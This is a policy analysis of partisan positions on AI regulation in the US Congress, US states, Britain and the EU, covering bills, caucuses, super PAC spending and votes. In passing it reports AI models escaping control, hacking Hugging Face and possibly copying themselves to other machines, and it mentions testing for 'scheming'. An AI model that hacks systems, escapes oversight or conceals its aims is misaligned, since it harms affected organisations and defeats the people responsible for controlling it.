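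Members can share the same fear despite those labels. Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, is one of the six, but he said humankind might have been better off never discovering AI. He thinks it is too late to stop, so the United States has to race. A Democrat could be just as afraid but conclude that the government should slow AI down.

Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, counted 42 senators (42%) and 120 representatives (28%) in the next Congress who had made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously. Claude did the first round of grading, and Amram then checked nearly all the senators but fewer of the representatives. Roe and Amram used different criteria, so their totals are not directly comparable. But a summer of AI hacks came between the two counts, and more members were probably talking about catastrophe by November.

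### What individual members fear

Three of the most worried Democrats have studied the technology. Bill Foster of Illinois is a physicist who used neural networks in the 1990s. He points out that many living things evolved to deceive others, and fears that AI could develop similarly. Don Beyer of Virginia is studying for a master's degree in machine learning and argues that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction is too large to ignore. Ted Lieu of California, who has a computer science degree, has said AI could "destroy the world, literally".

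Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, joined Beyer, Lieu and seven other representatives in a September letter asking House leaders for legislation. In the letter, they called the recent escapes by AI models "warning shots", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model.

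Josh Hawley's objection is partly moral. In a statement Roe collected, he said "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist". He also treats loss of control as a practical problem, and a Senate subcommittee he leads is investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wants investment in understanding and controlling AI systems that do AI research. He presents this as part of Trump's AI Action Plan, which may make the idea easier for other Republicans to support.

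Ted Cruz led the push for the moratorium on state laws in 2025, but by September 2026 he was calling AI's dangers "scary stuff", according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. He is working on a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune. Semafor quotes him as saying it deals with catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". Someone could support that bill without believing AI will ever act against its makers. Liccardo's concerns are broader and include AI systems pursuing goals their operators never intended.

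Republicans who want binding rules disagree with their party's leaders. Trump said in September that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction. House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could slow down if they wanted to, but that a moratorium on development would give up America's lead over China. Johnson also called Congress "obviously less qualified" than AI developers to write rules, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*.

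### How the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would work

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025. It would require the energy secretary to start a testing program for advanced AI within 90 days. The program would test for loss of control, use as a weapon, and "scheming", in which a model hides what it is trying to do. Its methods would include public and classified tests, simulated attacks and blind checks by outsiders, according to PRIA, a service that tracks legislation.

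Developers would have to provide their code, training data, model weights and details of the model's design on request. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists a fine of at least $1 million a day for breaking the rules. A year of daily fines would total at least $365 million, which is small next to the $1.4 trillion OpenAI has committed to spending over eight years.

The bill's effect depends heavily on what a company must do before releasing a model. PYMNTS describes criteria that a model would have to meet. According to LegisLetter's summary, however, the fine applies to developers that fail to participate or that deploy a model without complying. If complying only means taking the tests and handing over the materials, a company could release a model that did badly on the tests.

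The energy secretary would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year. The plan could recommend licensing, monitoring of chips and cloud services, or a new agency. LegisTrack mentions nationalization as one option for responding to an imminent or existential danger. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Giving the government the weights of every leading model would create another target for spies. But the Energy Department runs the laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it has more experience with dangerous secrets than most agencies. The bill's more immediate obstacle was the committee it was sent to, Senate Commerce, which Cruz chaired.

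### Shutdown switches and superintelligence

Later proposals go beyond testing. Crowell & Moring describe the first four in this table, and the fifth had no public text in September.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D) | Companies must be able to shut down their AI systems; the homeland security secretary could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents |
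| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Bans superintelligence and pauses advanced development until a new agency exists |
| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Ro Khanna (D) | Bars models that can improve themselves until safeguards exist; criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorized systems or disable safeguards |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley (R), Chris Murphy (D) | Makes operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking |
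| Catastrophic-risk bill (draft) | Klobuchar (D), Cruz (R), Thune (R) | Developers work with government experts to test models |

A shutdown switch is useful only if someone knows to use it. The September letter to House leaders noted that OpenAI took about a week to discover that its model had hacked Hugging Face. By then, a model might also have copied itself to other computers. Lieu's bill would still help with systems that remain on a company's own machines, and it would require much less of developers than a ban.

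Khanna's proposal would have to define self-improvement carefully. Developers already use AI to write some of the software for their research, so regulators would need to know how much human involvement keeps a project legal.

The bipartisan proposals in the table cover testing and legal liability, while proposals that could stop development come from the Democratic side. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill is an exception because its oversight plan could lead to licensing or even nationalization.

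### The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

On November 19, 2026, George Whitesides, a California Democrat, founded a House caucus on AI safety with Beyer and Nathaniel Moran. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) lists loss of control among the dangers the caucus will address. The caucus plans to develop and endorse bills, bring in experts after an AI incident, and help members outside the relevant committees take part.

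Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, calls the number of Republicans in the caucus notable, given the White House's opposition to regulation. They make up eight of the 29 members, including the co-chairs. Roughly 4% of House Republicans have joined, compared with 10% of House Democrats. Three of the eight represent Utah, where the White House had opposed Doug Fiefia's AI bill.

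Members who join the caucus do not necessarily want the same laws. Greg Casar would ban superintelligence, while Josh Gottheimer has proposed voluntary guidelines for AI agents. A caucus cannot summon witnesses or bring a bill to a vote, so its influence will depend on the committees and party leaders.

### Two political networks with opposite aims

Two networks of super PACs that promote AI tried to influence who sits in the next Congress. Each has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. The figures below come from NDTV Profit, Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), and Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

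| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Anthropic's Dario Amodei ($1 million) and other safety advocates; Anthropic funds a related nonprofit |
| Reported spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
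| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 (85%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |

Anthropic's donations are less direct than the table may suggest, because the company told the nonprofit not to spend the money on elections. The networks' spending totals add up to at least $117 million, but Stan cites a tracker that found only $79 million in House and Senate races. The totals probably include overhead and state races, including the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Byron Donalds's campaign for governor of Florida.

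Leading the Future's higher win rate doesn't show that it was more effective. Stan reports that the network put most of its general-election money into safe seats, where its candidates would almost certainly have won anyway. A fairer measure subtracts the expected number of wins without its help:

$$\text{extra wins}=W-\sum_i p_i$$

where $W$ is the number of backed candidates who won and $p_i$ is each candidate's chance of winning without the network. Suppose 42 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates had a 95% chance and the other six had a 50% chance. It should have expected about 43 wins, slightly more than the 41 it got, with two races still uncalled. If all 17 of Public First's candidates had a 50% chance, it should have expected 8.5 wins and got 10. But luck alone would produce at least 10 wins about 31% of the time. These chances are invented, but they show how the network with the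 lower win rate could have done better.

Spending on safe seats can still make sense for a group that wants access to legislators, since blocking a bill is easier than passing one. But access doesn't guarantee that legislators will support the group's positions. Donalds later supported state AI regulations that Leading the Future's donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails after winning.

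### The Bores primary and the South Carolina Senate race

Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge calculated a combined $21.3 million from federal election records, about $1.8 million less than the sum of those figures. The difference may come from Public First's rounding or from spending the analysis didn't count.

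Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so voters could reject Bores without rejecting AI safety. The side that spent less on the race won, but a legislator considering a similar law might still notice that the industry spent $8 million to punish Bores for his.

That spending also cost Leading the Future donations. After OpenAI employees protested, Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, later said he wouldn't give again.

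In South Carolina, the industry instead spent money to help a candidate, Republican Senator Darline Graham, who was defending a seat in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting her in the final weeks, according to Stan and to Miller and colleagues. NDTV Profit reports more than $4.1 million, perhaps because it used earlier filings or left out some of the groups' spending.

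Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Andrews campaigned on data centers, children's safety online and phone-free schools, so her victory is little evidence of how voters view catastrophic risk. Millions of dollars from AI investors did not prevent Graham's loss in a terrible year for Republicans.

### Did AI decide the election?

By December 1, Democrats had won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and held a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Many Democrats ran against the AI industry and won. In Texas and Ohio, for example, Gina Hinojosa and Sherrod Brown used voters' unease about data centers to help defeat Republican incumbents. But Democrats were winning across the country, so these victories don't show how much the issue helped.

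Anger over prices, the Iran war and corruption explains the national result better than AI does. Trump was also unpopular, and the president's party usually loses House seats in midterms. In Puck's July survey, only 2% of voters named AI as the country's biggest issue. If all of them had switched from Republican to Democrat because of it, the margin between the parties would have moved by four points, since each switch takes a vote from one party and adds one to the other.

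Four points could decide a close race, but the swing in South Carolina was more than 18 points. AI could have affected more people than the 2% who ranked it first, since many voters said data centers were a major factor in their vote. But AI would have had to decide at least 42 of the Democrats' victories to determine the House majority. In the Senate it would have had to decide six, because Vice President JD Vance would break a 50–50 tie.

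Party seems to have mattered more than a candidate's position on AI. Stan cites a tally showing that most Republicans backed by either network lost in the closest races. If voters had mainly judged candidates on AI, supporting stricter rules should have protected the Republicans backed by Public First. But a few close races are too small a sample to measure the difference.

Local ballot measures are better evidence than partisan elections of how voters view data centers, because people could oppose a project without choosing a party. Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 measures. There has been no similar vote on limiting dangerous models.

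The election may still change Congress's behavior if members believe AI decided races. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, told NDTV Profit that members will be more afraid of angry voters than of the industry's money. The election also brought in people who already wanted regulation, including Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, and Abdul El-Sayed, a senator-elect from Michigan who wants to ban superintelligence.

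Even if Democrats stay united, they will still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and 31 House Republicans, and the new caucus has only eight House Republicans. A bill on shutdown switches might not need enough votes to override a veto, because Trump has said he favors the switches.

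## Do Republican and Democratic states regulate AI differently?

Republican and Democratic states regulate many of the same uses of AI, such as deepfakes and AI in government agencies. They differ more in what they require of private companies. Democratic states have passed the best-known laws on frontier developers and on discrimination by AI systems. But Democratic governors have vetoed or weakened such laws, and a Republican legislator in Utah is trying to pass one.

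### Who writes the bills, and on what subjects?

*How different states are approaching AI* (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025) counted 260 state AI bills from the first half of 2025. Democrats introduced 173, Republicans introduced 84, and three had sponsors from both parties. Republicans held about 55% of state legislative seats, so the average Democratic legislator introduced roughly two and a half times as many AI bills as the average Republican. Party may not be the only reason, since Brookings' *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* notes that the states proposing the most bills are younger and wealthier as well as more Democratic.

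Republican and Democratic states both regulate children's safety, deepfakes and government use of AI. California passed laws on election deepfakes in 2024 and on children's use of companion chatbots in 2025. Montana's Republican governor signed limits on government use of AI, and Colorado's Democrats had already restricted facial recognition by police and schools. AEI's *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* describes an analysis in which public-sector rules were the most common subject of state AI bills in 2025, at 20%.

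Efforts to regulate AI discrimination and frontier developers are more distinctly Democratic. Dawson and colleagues found that bills with strict duties for AI developers or businesses came mostly from Democrats in states such as California, New York and New Jersey. Legislators in Republican-controlled Georgia and Iowa introduced bills modeled on Colorado's 2024 law against AI discrimination, but those bills died in committee, as did one in Democratic Maryland.

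The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* argues that state laws reflect a growing national consensus on AI. The institute defends state AI laws, so it has a reason to look for agreement among them. It is right that states agree on many subjects, but two states can agree that AI shouldn't discriminate and still write very different laws.

### What the laws require

Colorado's 2024 act required developers and businesses to take reasonable care to prevent AI systems from discriminating in important decisions, such as hiring and lending. Texas's 2025 act bans only systems that someone builds or uses with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company whose hiring program unintentionally rejected Black applicants far more often than others could therefore have broken Colorado's law but not Texas's. Giovanni Capriglione, the Republican who wrote the Texas act, had first proposed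 a bill much closer to Colorado's.

Colorado never enforced its stricter rule. Legislators postponed it until June 2026, and in May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies on notifying people. EPIC complained that the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast. Democrats controlled the state when both laws passed.

| Law | Main subject | Party in control | Final votes (lower house; senate) |
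|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho HB 118, 2019 | Courts' use of risk-assessment software | Republican | Unanimous |
| Colorado SB 169, 2021 | Discrimination in insurance | Democratic | Party line |
| Tennessee ELVIS Act, 2024 | Unauthorized AI imitations of voices | Republican | 93–0; 30–0 |
| Texas HB 149, 2025 | Deliberate misuse of AI; government use | Republican | 146–3; 31–0 |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Frontier developers | Democratic | 119–22; 58–1 |
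| California SB 53, 2025 | Frontier developers | Democratic | 59–7; 29–8 |

New York's legislature voted on the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to California's law, then signed it that December.

SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, which MultiState (2025) describes as incidents that injure 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. According to a California Legislature (2025) summary, developers of the most advanced models must publish their safety protocols, and the state attorney general can enforce the law.

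California's SB 53 lost Republican support as it became more demanding. The State Senate passed it 37–0 in May 2025, with all ten Republicans in favor, according to the roll call in a later California Legislature analysis. At that point the bill protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. In July its author, Democrat Scott Wiener, added requirements to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The Senate approved the final version 29–8 in September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Only three senators had not voted in May, so at least five of the eight opponents had supported the earlier version.

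### Four triggers for a partisan fight

*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, lists four things that can make a new issue partisan: policy tools like the ones Wiener added, how sponsors define the problem, who takes part in the debate, and which area of policy the bill becomes attached to.

| Trigger | More likely to unite the parties | More likely to divide them |
|---|---|---|
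| Problem definition | Secrecy, privacy, unknown risks | Racial bias |
| Policy tool | Notice and consent | Formal regulation, compulsory reporting |
| Participants | Academics; established businesses that AI threatens | Civil-rights groups opposing businesses that use AI |
| Policy area | Government's use of technology | Areas where the parties already disagree, such as insurance regulation |

AI affects many areas of policy, so a sponsor can often choose one where the parties disagree less. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping".

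In Idaho in 2019, Republican Greg Chaney proposed regulating software that helps courts decide which defendants to release before trial. His bill required the software to be free of bias. An opponent denied that the alleged bias existed, and a representative of defense lawyers said the bill would obstruct bail reform. Chaney dropped the bias requirement but kept one that the software's workings be open to the public, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. His main ally was a trade group for bail insurers, whose business would shrink if software led courts to release more people without bail.

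In 2019, Illinois legislators from both parties agreed to require employers to get applicants' consent before using AI to review their video interviews. A 2021 amendment required employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity if they relied only on AI to choose whom to interview in person. A small group of Republicans voted against the amendment, even though it had no enforcement provisions.

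Twelve civil-rights, consumer and economic-justice groups and 10 insurance associations took opposite sides on Colorado's 2021 insurance bill, and no academics testified. The next year, some Republicans voted for a bill on facial recognition, including legislators who had strongly opposed the insurance bill. Six academics supported it, and only two industry witnesses testified against it. Its sponsors had included both policing and education in the bill, which made the debate less like an ordinary fight over criminal justice.

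The four triggers are plausible, but we can't tell from these cases which matters most. Colorado's two bills differed in their subjects, witnesses and the businesses they affected, and any of these differences could explain the votes. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only bills that became law, which leaves out those that partisan opposition blocked.

### What legislators said in 2021 and 2022

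For the same study, Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states took part, a response rate of about 2%. Among respondents, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, and 65% overall wanted to start regulating immediately.

Democrats and Republicans disagreed about how to regulate AI. Among Democrats, 67% supported formal government regulation. Among Republicans, 38% did, while 53% preferred looser government oversight. They also disagreed about police use of AI, where 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits. For self-driving cars, 28% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans thought so.

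The sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. For answers near 50%, the 95% margin of error on a gap between them is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{43}+\frac{0.25}{84}}\approx0.18$$

or 18 points. The 29-point gap over formal regulation is therefore too large to blame on chance, but a real gap of 10 points over AI's risks could easily look like agreement. Legislators who answer a survey about AI may also be more interested in the subject than the 98% who ignored it.

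### Roll calls and local officials

State legislators' votes divide similarly. In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (2024), Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues analyzed more than 1,700 individual votes from 32 roll calls between 2019 and 2022. They separated bills that protect consumers, for example from discrimination, from other AI bills, which mostly promote economic development. With ideology and other characteristics held constant, a Democrat had a 99.8% chance of supporting a consumer-protection bill, compared with 84% for a Republican. The parties did not clearly differ on the other bills.

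The 16-point gap is modest. Most Republicans still voted yes, perhaps partly because bills that reach a final vote usually have enough support to pass. Parinandi and colleagues also found that AI votes grew more partisan over the period and by 2022 divided the parties more than the average vote did. But with only 32 roll calls, one bitter fight, like Colorado's over insurance, could noticeably change a year's average.

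Full Democratic control made a state somewhat more likely to adopt an AI law, though the evidence was weak. States were less likely to adopt one when unemployment or inflation rose. Parinandi suggested in the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025) that legislators don't want voters to blame them for lost jobs. He also said states had treated AI as a fairly normal policy problem, not a massive risk. Votes on these laws are therefore better evidence of views on discrimination and economic development than of views on catastrophe.

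Democratic and Republican local officials disagreed less about regulating AI after the release of ChatGPT. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. The share who thought government should regulate AI rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans, so the gap fell from 32 points to 16.

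These survey results don't contradict the trend in state votes, because respondents said whether government should regulate AI, while legislators vote on how to regulate it. Democratic and Republican local officials had similar expectations about most of AI's effects, but Democrats were more supportive of a wide range of specific policies. The officials also committed themselves to little by answering, since 57% thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years.

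### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

Before SB 53, Wiener proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, that divided California's Democrats. According to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*, it would have made developers of the largest models test them and publish safety protocols, to keep people from using the models to build chemical weapons or destroy the electric grid. Developers would also have needed a way to shut the models down and a yearly outside audit.

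Wiener and most Democrats in the legislature supported the bill. Nancy Pelosi opposed it, and eight other California Democrats in the US House asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. They worried that it would harm startups and researchers who use openly published models. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, arguing that it applied to large models even when people used them for harmless purposes and ignored smaller ones that could be just as dangerous.

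He then convened a group of experts, whose report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. SB 53 put these into law exactly a year after the veto. The law leaves out the vetoed bill's shutdown and audit requirements, and AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls it a "weaker sequel".

Democrats wrote, passed and vetoed the bill, so party loyalty can't explain the fight over it. The industry's importance to California probably explains more, though some opponents also had reasonable doubts about how to identify a dangerous model. Opponents can also change their positions. Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley, was among the eight House Democrats who opposed the bill, but two years later he was planning his own bill to restrict self-improving models.

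### A Republican frontier bill in Utah

Doug Fiefia's bill in Utah closely resembles SB 53. The bill would require AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report incidents to the state, and it would protect whistleblowers, according to Keith. Fiefia withdrew the bill in 2026 after the White House objected, but he plans to reintroduce it in the next session.

Utah legislators are also considering whether to require outside audits, which would go further than SB 53. They want to avoid expanding government, and they need a way to keep auditors independent of the companies that choose and pay them.

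Jacobson and colleagues' four triggers don't explain this bill's failure well. The bill relied on transparency, which both parties had supported in Idaho, and no Republican on the first committee to consider it voted against it. The opposition came from a Republican White House. Opposition from national leaders can evidently stop a bill that would otherwise appeal to both parties, even when its sponsor belongs to the president's party.

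### What the November elections could change

Democrats will have more power to pass state AI laws in 2027. They gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more states, according to Lau and colleagues. Republican governors will therefore have fewer chances to block Democratic bills, as Glenn Youngkin did in 2025 when he vetoed a Virginia bill on AI discrimination.

More laws on catastrophic risk won't necessarily follow. Many candidates promised action on data centers and digital surveillance. Newsom, Polis and Hochul all resisted or softened stricter AI rules. Some Democratic governors also want the industry's investment. Parinandi gives the example of Josh Shapiro, who has tried to make Pennsylvania a hub for data centers. Congress could also override some state laws.

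New attorneys general could have an effect sooner, because they can enforce existing laws. Democrats won that office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. In Texas, only the attorney general can enforce the 2025 AI act, so a Democrat will decide how aggressively to use a law that Republicans wrote. But the new attorney general will have to prove intent to win a discrimination case under it.

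## Do parties in Britain and the European Union divide along the same lines?

Parties in Britain and the European Union mostly don't divide along the same lines. In Britain, politicians have been more willing to support binding AI rules in opposition than in office. In the European Parliament, the main center-left and center-right groups have voted together for every major AI law. The European left and right disagree about police surveillance and how heavily to regulate industry, but in the sharpest dispute over the most powerful models, governments of the left, center and right jointly opposed Parliament.

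### Why a Conservative prime minister took up catastrophic risk

In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to discuss AI's dangers, including existential ones. That October he said in a speech that humanity could lose control of AI completely in the most unlikely but extreme cases. He added that people shouldn't lose sleep over it. A week later he hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park.

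Sunak seems to have taken the warnings seriously, but he also had political reasons to act on them. Britain had left the EU and wanted a new role in the world. It was home to DeepMind, and it could invite both the United States and China to a summit.

Sunak's approach was also easy for his party to accept, because it disliked regulation. He said Britain would not "rush to regulate" something legislators did not yet understand. He set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models with the companies' voluntary cooperation, and left other AI rules to existing regulators. In February 2024, his government conceded that every country would eventually need AI laws. Sunak shared the safety advocates' main fear but chose a remedy close to the voluntary testing Trump accepted in 2026.

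### Labour's missing bill

Labour went further in its manifesto for the July 2024 election, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025). In the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, the new Labour government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation".

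In January 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which was mostly about computing power, data and getting more people to use AI. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped Sunak organize the Bletchley summit, wrote the plan. In February, three days after Vance's Paris speech, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the testing body the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on threats such as weapons and cyberattacks, not on bias or free speech. The institute still studied loss of control, so the change was smaller than the new name implied.

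Labour first planned a narrow bill requiring companies to submit models like those behind ChatGPT to the institute for testing. Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare* reports that ministers postponed it to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment. Kyle promised a broader bill later that would also cover copyright.

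The broader bill tied rules for a few frontier developers to a bitter dispute between AI companies and artists, which had already delayed a separate data bill as it passed between the two houses of Parliament. The planned rules for frontier models might have done little about existing products. A witness told a UK parliamentary committee that ministers had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". By March 2026, the government had published neither a bill nor a consultation, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* (2026).

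Ministers meanwhile put more effort into spreading AI. In *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* (2026), Kendall, who had replaced Kyle, repeated the goal of making Britain the fastest adopter in the G7 group of rich democracies. She planned a "Regulating for Growth" bill that would set up a program for companies to try out AI products. In *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*, Hansen, on Labour's left, calls this a much weaker substitute for the manifesto promise and suspects that American technology companies captured British policy. Lobbying may have mattered, but Labour also badly wanted economic growth and good relations with Trump.

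### After the summer of 2026

The AI hacks of summer 2026 revived the argument within Labour. Darren Jones, a former minister under Starmer, wrote an open letter urging the United Nations to step in. Another Labour MP, Alex Sobel, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security by subverting or sidestepping human authorities. The bill would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources needed to build such a system.

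The American bill by Sanders and Casar leaves room for argument over whether a machine has matched human intelligence. Sobel's definition avoids that argument, but a regulator would have to judge whether a system could escape official control before it escaped. Sobel's bill has no government support and is unlikely to get far, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

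On September 14 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and members of the House of Lords, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Its *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025) lists the members present at one hearing, including four from Labour, three Conservatives, two Liberal Democrats and an independent chair. The call therefore didn't come from one party, though the committee can't make the government legislate. The committee's subject is also wider than catastrophic risk, since AI can violate people's rights without threatening anyone's life.

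Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer in 2026, has since made loss of control over AI a priority. At the end of November he told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his plans. He will chair a new cabinet committee on AI and use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would ensure that people can step in when AI goes wrong, that developers report incidents quickly, and that independent experts check how developers manage risks.

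Burnham warns of AI's danger more strongly than Starmer but has not yet gone further on legislation. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help. The legislation he promised to pass covers the cybersecurity of essential services and data centers, not the training of frontier models. His government has rejected a "kill switch" for AI emergencies, according to Mondaq, although Trump has spoken in favor of such switches.

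### The other British parties

The other parties last set out full programs in their 2024 manifestos. These predate the attack on Hugging Face and are only a rough guide to how the parties would vote on a frontier AI bill now.

| Party | Position in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Conservatives | More than £1.5 billion for computing clusters; research into using AI safely; no new AI law |
| Liberal Democrats | One regulatory framework for AI across the economy; an immediate halt to live facial recognition |
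| Greens | Precautionary regulation, coordinated with Europe |
| Reform UK | No commitment on frontier AI |

Conservatives have been freer to support regulation since they lost power. Viscount Camrose, Sunak's AI minister, joined more than 100 parliamentarians in late 2025 in calling for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Another Conservative peer, Lord Holmes, has repeatedly introduced a bill to create an AI authority. Neither man sets party policy, but their views make it hard to call AI safety a left-wing cause in Britain.

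Reform UK, Nigel Farage's populist party, is closest to the American right on online speech. It has promised to repeal the Online Safety Act, a 2023 law that makes platforms deal with illegal and harmful content, because it considers the law censorship. Reform could still support regulating frontier developers, as Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, has done with his bills in the United States.

British voters are unlikely to be deeply split by party on whether government should be able to stop a dangerous product. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reported by Mediafax, 88% wanted it to have that power. If one adult in five supports a particular party, most of that party's supporters could disagree only if they made up at least 10 of the remaining 12 percentage points. The gap between parties could still be sizable.

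### How party groups shaped the EU's AI Act

Members of the European Parliament sit in groups of like-minded national parties. No group has a majority, so each law needs a coalition. The Parliament must also agree on a text with the Council, which represents national governments. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. Brando Benifei of the center-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D) and Dragoș Tudorache of the liberal group Renew Europe led the act through Parliament.

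The table shows the percentage of voting members in each group who voted for and against; the rest abstained. The 2023 figures come from HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the 2024 figures from its second page with that title, and the 2026 figures from its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

| Group, roughly from left to right | Negotiating position, June 2023 | Final AI Act, March 2024 | Omnibus, June 2026 |
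|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 39 / 6 | 14 / 72 | 20 / 76 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 98 / 0 | 91 / 9 | 76 / 4 |
| S&D (center-left) | 98 / 2 | 99 / 0 | 88 / 3 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 91 / 1 | 90 / 2 | 84 / 0 |
| European People's Party, EPP (center-right) | 89 / 4 | 97 / 1 | 99 / 0 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists, ECR | 61 / 13 | 64 / 14 | 17 / 0 |
| Identity and Democracy (far right, until 2024) | 35 / 6 | 77 / 2 | – |
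| Patriots for Europe (far right, since 2024) | – | – | 26 / 8 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right, since 2024) | – | – | 0 / 0 |
| All members | 80 / 5 | 85 / 7 | 65 / 9 |

Support in each column is highest in the middle and lower at both ends, so these votes did not divide left from right. Even so, most members of the two groups furthest to the right voted for the final AI Act in 2024, which is hard to imagine American conservatives doing if they consider AI regulation a threat to free speech.

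### The quarrel over facial recognition

Left and right disagreed most clearly over whether police could use AI to identify people in public from live camera footage. The Commission had proposed a ban with exceptions, but Parliament's committees removed the exceptions. In return, the EPP got permission for police to search recorded footage with a court's approval. It then surprised the other groups by trying to restore live identification, according to Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying*.

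*MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* (Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, 2023) lists the three cases in which the EPP wanted to allow live facial recognition: finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks, and detecting criminals wanted under a European arrest warrant. Geoffroy Didier, a French EPP member, accused the other groups of putting ideology ahead of safety. He meant safety from criminals, while his opponents considered mass surveillance the danger.

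Parliament rejected an EPP passage defending live identification by 327 votes to 233. The EPP is unlikely to have lost because many of its members were at Silvio Berlusconi's funeral, an explanation a journalist suggested (Brussels Signal, 2023). It lost by 94 votes, and only 85 members from all groups missed the final vote on the Act that day.

The EPP later got most of what it wanted because national governments insisted on exceptions for the police. The final Act allows live identification in limited cases similar to those the EPP had proposed, usually after a judge or independent authority approves. This may help explain why the Left, which mostly abstained in 2023, voted against the Act in 2024, while support rose in the EPP and on the far right.

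### Governments against Parliament on powerful models

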